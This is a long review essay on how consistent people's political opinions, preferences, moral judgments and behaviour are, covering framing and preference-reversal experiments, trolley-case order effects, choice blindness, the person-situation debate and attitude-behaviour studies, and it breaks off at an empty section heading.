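Most of this research judges people's opinions by whether they fit the left–right packages that parties offer. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) show that these packages vary between countries. They combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed respondents on several scales, including a social one (on issues such as abortion, homosexuality and immigrants) and an economic one (on redistribution and welfare). In the United States, the two scales correlated at .54, so socially liberal people tended to be economically left-wing. Across the 96 countries where the researchers could test this, the median correlation was .01, and in Hungary it was −.16.

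Converse found that constraint was strongest among people who followed politics closely. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same in ten countries where social and economic opinions did go together, with the correlation rising from .12 in the least interested third of the public to .28 in the most interested third. Elsewhere, the two kinds of opinion were unrelated even among the most interested. Attentive people therefore seem to learn whichever package of opinions their country's parties offer. If thinking hard about politics were enough to lead people to the left–right package, this should have happened in more countries. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) similarly argues that Americans use "liberal" and "conservative" as meaningful signals but do not derive their opinions from an ideology.

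Politicians may not derive their opinions from a coherent value system either. Coppock and Green (2022) found that the opinions of a political elite went together in the static sense but lacked dynamic constraint. Their experiment suggests that the opinions may go together because elites are more likely to be criticized for taking inconsistent positions. A politician may then learn to keep consistent opinions without having more orderly values than anyone else.

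A person whose opinions don't follow a party's package may still have a coherent value system. Rosa, an invented voter, opposes both abortion and the death penalty and wants generous welfare payments, all because she thinks the state should protect life. An American left–right scale would put her near the middle and make her look confused or lukewarm. According to Freeder and colleagues, many less informed respondents similarly look moderate because they often take strong positions on single questions, some liberal and some conservative, which average out near the middle. *SimPol* (2026) describes a newer line of research that maps each person's beliefs as a network and looks for coherence in the links between them. This method could in principle show that Rosa's opinions are coherent.

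Rosa would pass Converse's test, because she would give the same answers two years later. Many of his respondents changed their answers, and he was right that a hidden personal system poorly explains answers that keep changing. But these respondents may have a relevant value and lack only an opinion on the policy. Someone can care a great deal about poor people and have no idea whether foreign economic aid helps them. In Stuart Armstrong's terms, that person's view of foreign aid is underdefined, not contradictory.

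Converse describes a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people against the rich, but who also firmly believed that private business should handle housing and electric power. Converse thought the man didn't know what socialists usually believe, and would have answered differently if the question had told him. The man's concern for working people seems to have been real. He had not connected it to this policy, or perhaps he thought private firms would serve workers better, in which case his views didn't conflict.

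Other cases come closer to real incoherence. Converse cites surveys in which Americans broadly supported principles of freedom and tolerance, but much of that support disappeared when they were asked about specific cases. He believed that people sincerely held both opinions and had never compared them. He describes an experiment that makes this plausible. The psychologist McGuire scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the connections. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less.

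## Experiments in which the same question gets different answers

Someone who answers a survey question differently two years later may have changed their mind, misread the question or never had an opinion. Experimenters can narrow this down by keeping the options the same and changing only the description, the order or the way people have to answer. If the change gives people no new information, a settled preference should stay the same.

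Some experimenters give both versions of a question to the same people and see who switches answers. Others randomly assign each person to one version. They can't observe individuals switching, but the two groups differ only by chance, so a gap of 50 percentage points between them means that about half the people or more would have answered differently given the other version.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

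In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between bets in pairs like this one.

| | Win | Lose | Average result per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | +$3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for that ticket as for the other. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern called preference reversal. On average, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average result and the long shots $3.56 above theirs. At those rates, the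 tickets in the table would cost $3.88 and $7.50.

Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each student had one true preference and sometimes made mistakes when choosing or pricing. No error rates fit the results, and the closest fit predicted that mismatches would be equally common in both directions. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. They weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong when they later reversed it as when they did not.

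Lichtenstein and Slovic think people approach the two tasks differently. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. More students priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

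These bets were imaginary, so the researchers ran a third experiment in which 14 students played for money. Each student made every decision three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

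Economists had good reason to doubt the result, since much of their theory assumes that choices and prices reflect the same preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They thought students might not answer carefully when nothing was at stake. But students who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time with real stakes, compared with 56% without them.

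### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing how options are described can also reverse choices about matters more serious than bets. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

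Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to take a sure gain over a gamble, but to gamble rather than accept a sure loss. Describing the outcomes as people "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, while describing them as people who "die" sets it at zero.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. The effect was about half its original size (a standardised difference of 0.60 instead of 1.13), but it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and varied between samples no more than would be expected by chance.

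Misreading the options may contribute to the framing effect, but it isn't the main cause. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then be better in the first version, so choosing differently would be sensible. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions shrank from 32 to 16 points, though this reduction could have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about two and a half times as many people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the added word.

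Personal experience of the COVID pandemic doesn't seem to have protected people from the framing effect. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports an experiment from autumn 2020 in which 1,000 Americans answered a version of the question about lifting COVID restrictions. The certain option was only about 5 points more popular when the question mentioned lives saved than when it mentioned deaths, and that gap could be due to chance. But Gaines's wording also made it easier to see that the two options saved the same number of people on average, and most of the 11 other pandemic results he collected showed a clear framing effect. In his own experiment, the gap was larger, at about 20 points, among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, though that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

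Klein and colleagues also tested questions about political principles. In a 1941 American survey, 62% of respondents said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. The difference was larger in the new samples. In another pair of questions, people were more willing to let in reporters from a hostile country if they had first said whether that country should admit reporters from theirs. The earlier question may remind people of their belief in treating both sides alike, which they then apply, so this second effect isn't necessarily a fault.

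But answers don't shift with every small change in the setting. Pictures containing an American flag did not make Americans more conservative, and a faint background image of banknotes did not make people more supportive of the existing social system. Earlier, smaller studies had found both effects.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In some experiments, changing a detail that ought to matter hardly changes people's answers. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, a pattern researchers call scope insensitivity.

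These answers work out to 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third, so people were more likely putting a price on helping birds, or on being someone who helps, than on each bird. But the questionnaire described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who cared about the population's survival had little reason to offer much more for the largest number. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed similar surveys and concluded that in most of them people did offer more money for a larger benefit. They usually don't offer proportionally more, though.

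People may also judge by proportion when asked about human lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997), participants considered a programme that would save 4,500 refugees. They thought it more worthwhile if the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should not care how big the camp is, and few people would say, if asked directly, that a life is worth less in a larger camp.

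### Moral cases in a different order

We might expect moral philosophers to answer more consistently, because they spend years looking for principles that fit their judgments about cases. A standard pair of cases involves a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to shove someone into its path. Most people think pushing the person is worse than diverting the boxcar.

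In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Their larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Across both groups, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or a similar case. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push the same when they saw Switch first, compared with 45% when they saw Push first.

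A wish to be consistent may cause this inconsistency. People who have just condemned pushing see that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and they become less willing to approve of it. But people who have first approved of flipping the switch still don't approve of pushing. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes the same one-sided pattern in earlier research, where order changes judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only when those actions come right after one they reject. If this pattern holds, people's view of pushing someone to their death is fairly firm, much more so than their view of diverting a boxcar.

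Expertise did not make answers more consistent. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Philosophers were also as sensitive as other participants to the wording of a version of the disease problem. 79% of them took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. Half the participants were told to think about other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others on the boxcar cases, but their order and framing effects were no smaller.

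Order may even affect which principles philosophers accept. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers in the first study endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel suspects that some of them chose a principle to justify judgments they had already made. However, the follow-up did not replicate this result. In that study, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The evidence that order affects judgments about particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles.

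### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people would notice that their moral opinions had been reversed. They asked 160 people in Sweden to mark on a clipboard survey how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some participants saw general principles and others saw current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning underneath. Their marks stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should not.

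The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud, including the two altered ones, and to explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

Inattention can't fully explain this, because the participants read the altered statements aloud and gave reasons for them. But people can give reasons for either side of many questions, and participants who saw their own mark on the page had good grounds to think the answer was theirs. Some may also have noticed the change and been too embarrassed to say so. The experiment is strong evidence that people can fluently defend a moral opinion they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. It is weaker evidence that they had no opinion, since nearly a third of participants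 rejected both reversals and many others rejected one.

### Do people construct their preferences?

Paul Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no ready-made answer to questions like these and work one out when asked. The question influences which considerations they use and how much weight they give each one. This is a stronger claim than saying that people misreport what they want, because if someone had no preference between two bets until a researcher asked, neither their choice nor their price can be the true answer.

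A common reply is that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. A student who has never sold a lottery ticket may be bad at setting prices. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested this with auctions in which participants learned the results immediately. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds prices mostly agreed with choices. John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, found a similar effect of experience among collectors of sports memorabilia. Inexperienced traders were much more reluctant than experienced ones to swap an item they had just received for another of similar value.

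These results support the reply for goods that people trade often. But the Las Vegas gamblers had both stakes and familiarity and still reversed their preferences, which shows that neither is enough without useful feedback. Even in the auctions, participants may have learned what price a bet usually fetches rather than how much they want it. Collins and James (2015) attribute preference reversals to both the answering method and some randomness in people's choices. If they are right, a person can have real preferences that any single answer reflects imperfectly.

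People seldom get this kind of feedback on moral choices. Unlike a person who overpays for a ticket and soon finds out, someone who gives too little weight to the 200,000th bird never learns of the mistake. The evidence from markets is therefore a weak reason to expect people's moral judgments to become more consistent with practice.

### Budget choices

The best evidence for coherent preferences comes from experiments that keep the format the same and change the prices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In every problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had a 50% chance. A unit in one account might cost twice as much as a unit in the other, and these prices changed from problem to problem.

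Suppose Pieter has 100 tokens. In the first problem, a unit in account X costs 1 token and a unit in account Y costs 2, and he spends all his tokens on 20 units of X and 40 of Y. In the second problem the prices are swapped, and he spends all 100 tokens on 40 units of X and 20 of Y. In each problem he could have bought the other combination for 80 tokens, so he seems to prefer the first combination in the first problem and the second combination in the second. No stable preferences in which more money is better can produce both choices.

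The researchers scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction. Pieter's contradiction disappears if each budget falls to 80 tokens, because the alternative he rejected would then exceed his budget, so he scores 0.80. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average in the Dutch sample was 0.88, well above what random choices would produce, though some people scored much lower. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even among people with similar income and education, which suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

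A person can score high on the budget test and still show a large framing effect. The 25 problems all looked alike, so a participant could apply one rule throughout. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were also quite consistent when they only had to set prices, with 70% never pricing a safe bet above the long shot it was paired with. Their answers conflicted when they moved from pricing to choosing. The budget test also doesn't measure whether a rule is sensible, since a person who always puts everything into account X passes it perfectly. Other researchers have used the same method to study how consistently people give money away.

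### What people do when they see the conflict

One way to separate inattention from unsettled values is to show people the conflict and see whether they resolve it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. In all, 73% made both choices. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When a separate group of 86 saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better pair. The first group had not combined the options themselves, so their choices are not evidence that they valued anything odd.

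Preference reversals are harder to dismiss in this way. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and urged them to make their answers agree. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter showed how she could use their answers to take their points repeatedly. Two refused to change anything. One student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safer bet at 400, yet preferred to play the safer bet. In the interview transcript, he accepts that these answers conflict but keeps his preference, and he thinks that lowering his price for the long shot below 400 would misstate what it is worth to him.

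That student cared about both safety and a large prize throughout. He had no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and the two tasks led him to use different rates. The disease problem can be read the same way. Everyone wants to save lives, but the wording changes how willing they are to risk lives they could save for certain. Philosophers who judged Switch more harshly after Push presumably still cared about the five people on the track. In these cases, people's values seem more stable than the weight they give each value when two conflict. Choice blindness is a more serious challenge to the idea that values are stable, because participants defended the opposite of their original position.

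Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there may be no fixed rate at which people trade one value against another. They imagine a university choosing between a better researcher and a better teacher. The selectors can compare the candidates on research or on teaching, but on this view they have no common scale for saying how much teaching makes up for a given amount of research. If so, Walasek and Brown expect people to choose inconsistently. However, they deliberately leave gambles out of their argument, and selectors do manage to make such appointments. A committee that agreed beforehand how much teaching should count could also apply that rule to every candidate, even if a different rule would have been just as reasonable.

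## Whether people behave the same way from one situation to the next

People who give inconsistent answers to questions about bets or boxcars might still behave consistently when they have something to gain or someone to help. To find out, researchers have to compare people's behavior across situations, ideally by watching the same people in several. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this with American schoolchildren in a study published between 1928 and 1930. More than 10,000 children took part, according to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*. Psychologists generally trace their long argument over the consistency of personality to this study.

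### Cheating at school

Hartshorne and May gave children chances to cheat without obvious risk. In one test, they secretly copied pupils' answer sheets, then returned the originals with a key so the pupils could mark their own work. Comparing the originals with the copies showed who had changed their answers. Another test required children to mark small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant they had peeked. Other tests let children keep a coin, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or lie about having cheated.

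Children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different way. Psychologists usually quote an average correlation of about .23 between one test of honesty and another. If scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of children would be in the same half of the group (more honest or less honest) on both tests, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that children don't have a general trait of honesty, only habits tied to particular situations.

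The correlation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty, since a pupil who knows all the answers has no reason to change any. A child may also care about marks but not about money, or may not think of getting help with homework as cheating. And a low correlation doesn't mean that every child is inconsistent. Krahe points out that if two people in a group of four behave consistently and the other two change dramatically, the group's correlation can still be low. When Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests in 1963, he found a modest general tendency towards honesty.

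Supervision also affected how many children cheated. Time magazine reported that when May tested 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan, about 3% cheated even when teachers watched closely, and more did so when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. The children were therefore not absolutely consistent, but their rank order could have stayed the same, with the most dishonest cheating under any conditions and others joining in as the risk of getting caught fell. The correlation of .23 indicates that the rank order changed too.

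### Mischel's argument

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour is generally inconsistent across situations. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, Mischel claimed that correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceed .30, or .40 at most. Mischel inferred that broad traits such as honesty or friendliness are little help in predicting what a person will do. Situationists added that situations must therefore matter more than traits.

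Funder replies that a correlation of .40 is not small. By one common calculation, an observer could use it to predict which of two things a person will do and be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That overstates the accuracy, because the calculation treats both the trait and the behaviour as having only two possible values. For scores that follow a bell curve, the equivalent is about 63%.

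His other, stronger reply is that situations don't necessarily predict behaviour well just because traits predict it weakly. Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations into correlations and got figures of about .40 or less. A correlation of .40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in behaviour, so knowing either the trait or the situation alone would leave most of it unexplained. A later review put the typical effect in social psychology at .21. Comparing traits with situations this way is rough, though, because a situation's effect depends on how strongly the experimenters change it.

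The chapter also argues that traits require only rank-order consistency. For example, the most talkative person at a party will probably be the most talkative in a queue at a government office. Habits of expression, such as how loudly people speak, tend to be steadier than attempts to achieve something, such as impressing someone. Cheating for a better mark is an attempt to achieve something, so honesty may be one of the traits where consistency is harder to find.

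### Seminarians in a hurry

One of the experiments that Funder and Ozer converted has become a standard example of the power of situations. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk. The topic was either jobs for seminary graduates or the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have walked past. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

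| What the assistant told the student | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The next room would not be ready for a few minutes | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| The next room was ready | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| The student was already late | 1 of 10 | 10% |

These groups are very small. If two more of the late students had helped, the last figure would have been 30%. The sample was also too small to settle whether the topic of the talk mattered. Of the students due to speak about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is too large to rule out an effect of thinking about the parable.

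Most of the hurried students remembered the man afterwards and agreed that he might have needed help. Some said they hadn't seen it that way at the time. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided not to stop. Darley and Batson note that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, and suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" explains their behavior. If so, concern for others gave the students reason both to help the man and to keep hurrying for the experimenter.

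Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would offer help, but they did predict how the 16 who offered it would behave. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist after the man said he was fine, for example by insisting on taking him for coffee. The researchers suggest that people decide in an instant whether to stop, and that personality can have more influence on what they do next. They noticed this pattern only after the experiment and in very few people, so it needs confirmation.

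The experiment shows that being in a hurry makes people less likely to help. But each student met the man only once, so we can't tell from the results whether the students who stopped would also have been the most helpful in other situations, which is the kind of consistency Hartshorne and May tried to measure.

### A dime in a phone booth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes a 1972 study by Isen and Levin in which a woman dropped some papers near people who had just used a payphone. Of those who had found a dime in the coin return, 88% helped her, compared with 4% of those who had not. Finding a dime is hardly a reason to help a stranger, whereas being in a hurry is at least some reason to walk past, so if the dime caused this difference, the behavior would be harder to explain as a sensible response to the situation.

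Isen and Levin's study was about the same size as the seminary experiment, and later attempts to find similar effects have failed. In a 1975 follow-up, people who used the phone came across an apparently lost letter instead of dropped papers. *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a failed attempt by Weyant and Clark (1976) to repeat that follow-up, in which people who found a dime were no more likely than others to mail the letter. *Feeling Good and Helping* reports two more field studies, which did not support a link between receiving an unearned reward and then helping someone. Neither paper repeated the original study exactly, but together they make a difference as large as 84 percentage points hard to believe.

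Philosophers including John Doris and Gilbert Harman have used findings like these to question how far good character ensures good conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that some well-known results in social psychology have failed to replicate, but argues that many kinds of evidence support the broader finding that behaviour is surprisingly sensitive to situations. The effects of hurry and supervision are more reliable examples of this than the effect of finding a dime.

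### Bystanders on camera

Other experiments found that people were less likely to help in a simulated emergency when others were present than when they were alone. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and many experiments have replicated it. John Darley and Bibb Latané began this research after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, but later researchers have questioned that account.

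Recordings of real conflicts look more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, covers 219 street-camera recordings of arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, for example by stepping between the people involved or pulling an aggressor away. The rate did not clearly differ between the three cities, and help was more likely when more people were present.

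This finding doesn't contradict the bystander effect, as Philpot and colleagues make clear, because it measures whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. The recordings showed an average of about 16 bystanders, fewer than 4 of whom intervened, so roughly three-quarters took no visible action. If 16 people each had only a 14% chance of stepping in and decided independently, at least one would do so about 91% of the time (1 − 0.86¹⁶). A victim can therefore have good reason to expect help even if no particular bystander is likely to give it.

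The high figure may partly reflect how the researchers collected and coded the recordings. They counted a calming gesture as an intervention, and the cameras covered busy inner-city areas with many bars. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count anyone who only shouted at the attacker to stop. Earlier studies based on police files or observers in bars found that bystanders stepped in to calm things down in 11% to 74% of cases. None of this research follows the same bystanders from one conflict to another, so it provides little evidence about how consistently any one person behaves.

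### Averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein made the main statistical reply to Mischel in 1979. He argued for averaging each person's behavior over many occasions, for the same reason that researchers average survey answers. Someone may cheat on one test because they are tired or the teacher has left the room, but the effects of such circumstances mostly cancel out over many tests.

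The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In this formula, *r* is the average correlation between two single acts, *k* is the number of acts averaged, and *r_k* is the expected correlation between that average and the average of *k* other acts of the same sort. With Hartshorne and May's correlation of .23 and ten acts, *r_k* is 2.3 / 3.07, or about .75. A child's average over ten tests of honesty should therefore predict their average over another ten quite well.

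The average should predict the next single test much less well. Its correlation with one new act is the square root of the product of *r* and r_k, or about .42 for ten acts.

| Acts in the average | Correlation with an average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 5 | .60 | .37 |
| 10 | .75 | .42 |
| 50 | .94 | .46 |

The last column can never exceed .48, the square root of .23, however long the record, because averaging removes the accidents from past acts but not from the new act being predicted. Epstein's reply therefore works for someone choosing a flatmate, who wants to know how a person will usually behave, but is much less useful for predicting whether that person will resist one particular temptation. For single acts, Mischel's limit of about .40 is close to what the formula predicts.

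The formula also assumes that the new acts are like the old ones. Krahe reports that Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) found friendly and conscientious behaviour to be very stable when the same or a similar situation came up again, but not very consistent across different situations. By the same reasoning, a child's behaviour on ten spelling tests might be a good guide to whether the child will cheat on another, but not to whether the child will steal.

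Few people in this debate dispute that personality is stable over time. Ratings of people's traits, whether by themselves or by others, correlate at .70 or more over periods of up to thirty years. Behaviour is harder to follow for that long because a trait may appear differently at different ages. An aggressive child may hit others or break their toys, but researchers would learn little by looking for the same acts twenty years later.

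### Patterns in how people vary

In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that psychologists had looked for consistency in the wrong place. A person's behavior can vary between situations and still follow a stable pattern, which they described as a set of if-then rules. An invented example shows how often two boys at a summer camp lose their tempers.

| | Leo | Max |
|---|---|---|
| If another child teases him | 8 times in 10 | 2 times in 10 |
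| If an adult tells him off | 2 times in 10 | 8 times in 10 |
| Average | 5 times in 10 | 5 times in 10 |

Leo and Max are equally bad-tempered on average, but their rank order is inconsistent because Leo is angrier in one situation and Max in the other. If the same pattern appears the following week, though, both boys are quite predictable. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright found patterns of this kind in observations of children at a real summer camp. On this view, people are consistent when they respond to each kind of situation in a stable way.

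Whether someone behaves consistently depends on how they perceive each situation. Leo may find teasing humiliating, while Max may think of it as a game. Krahe thinks this kind of consistency, which she calls coherence, is the most promising way to settle the debate, but she noted at the start of the 1990s that nobody had yet looked for it on a large scale. Coherence is also easy to find by accident, because any list of someone's acts will form some pattern. A pattern is evidence of consistency only if it predicts acts the researchers have not yet seen.

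William Fleeson instead describes consistency as the stability of the whole distribution of a person's behaviour. His method resembles the Polish study of value states, but participants rate their current behaviour, such as how outgoing they are being on a scale from 1 to 7, several times a day for a couple of weeks. One person's ratings might run from 2 to 7 with an average of 5, and another's from 1 to 6 with an average of 4. At any given moment, the second person may well be more outgoing than the first, but over the next two weeks each person's ratings will probably have much the same average and spread as before.

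Fleeson (2004) therefore argues in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that both sides were right. Traits don't predict momentary behaviour very strongly, as situationists argued, but they predict a person's typical behaviour over long periods very well. Unlike Mischel and Shoda's rules, Fleeson's distributions don't show which situations a behaviour occurs in, so Leo and Max could have identical distributions of anger even though they get angry in different situations. The distributions also usually depend on people's own reports of how they are behaving.

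According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the main participants in the debate now accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation. They still disagree about how best to describe the differences between people and how much those differences should matter in ethics.

### Moral conduct in daily life

More recently, researchers have tried to observe moral behaviour outside the laboratory without relying on people's own accounts. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Kathryn Bollich and colleagues (2016) had 186 people wear a small recorder that switched itself on for short periods over one or two weekends, then listened to the recordings for moral behaviour, such as showing sympathy or gratitude. Differences between people were fairly stable, about as stable as differences in morally neutral habits of speech, such as how often someone uses prepositions.

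That is better evidence of stable moral conduct than a questionnaire could provide. But showing gratitude usually requires little sacrifice, and one weekend is often much like another, with the same family and friends. The recordings therefore mostly measure stability over time in familiar settings, where Mischel and Peake also found it. They don't show whether the people who sounded most sympathetic at home would also be the most honest in an exam or the most likely to stop for a stranger when running late.

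## How far people act on the values they state

Some researchers compare what people say with what they do. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was open and common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, campsites and restaurants, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to each place to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

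LaPiere published these results in 1934 as *Attitudes vs. Actions*. They became the standard example of people not doing what they say, although in this case people behaved better than their answers suggested. The comparison has serious flaws. Nearly half the businesses didn't reply, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, which may have brought a stereotype to mind, while the clerks had met two well-dressed guests travelling with a white professor. Refusing by post was also easier than refusing in person, which would have meant making a scene.

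### From attitudes to acts

Allan Wicker's *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) reviewed several dozen studies and found that attitudes were only weakly related to behaviour, with correlations rarely above .30 and often close to zero. A year earlier, Mischel had reported much the same limit for correlations between personality traits and behaviour.

Later estimates are higher. In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, Stephen Kraus (1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would be in the same half of the group on both, compared with 50% by chance.

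How far people act on the values they state depends a lot on how closely the question matches the act. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women several questions about contraception and found out two years later which of them had used the pill.

| What the women rated | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
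| Using birth control pills in the next two years | .57 |

A woman may approve of birth control and still have many reasons not to take the pill, such as wanting a baby or worrying about side effects. She can answer a general question about birth control without considering those reasons, but when asked about taking the pill herself, she is likely to weigh them and so has mostly decided by the time she answers. Kraus found the same contrast in eight studies that compared the two kinds of question directly. The average correlation with behavior was .54 for attitudes closely matched to the behavior and .13 for general attitudes.

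The last question in the table gives a better prediction, but the woman's answer to it is nearly a forecast of her own behaviour, and an accurate forecast shows little about whether she acts on her values. Another solution is to keep the general question and measure more acts. Weigel and Newman (1976) found that people's concern for the environment correlated at only about .3 with single acts such as signing a petition or recycling, but at .62 with an index of 14 such acts, as we would expect from Epstein's argument for averaging.

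### How well general values predict behaviour

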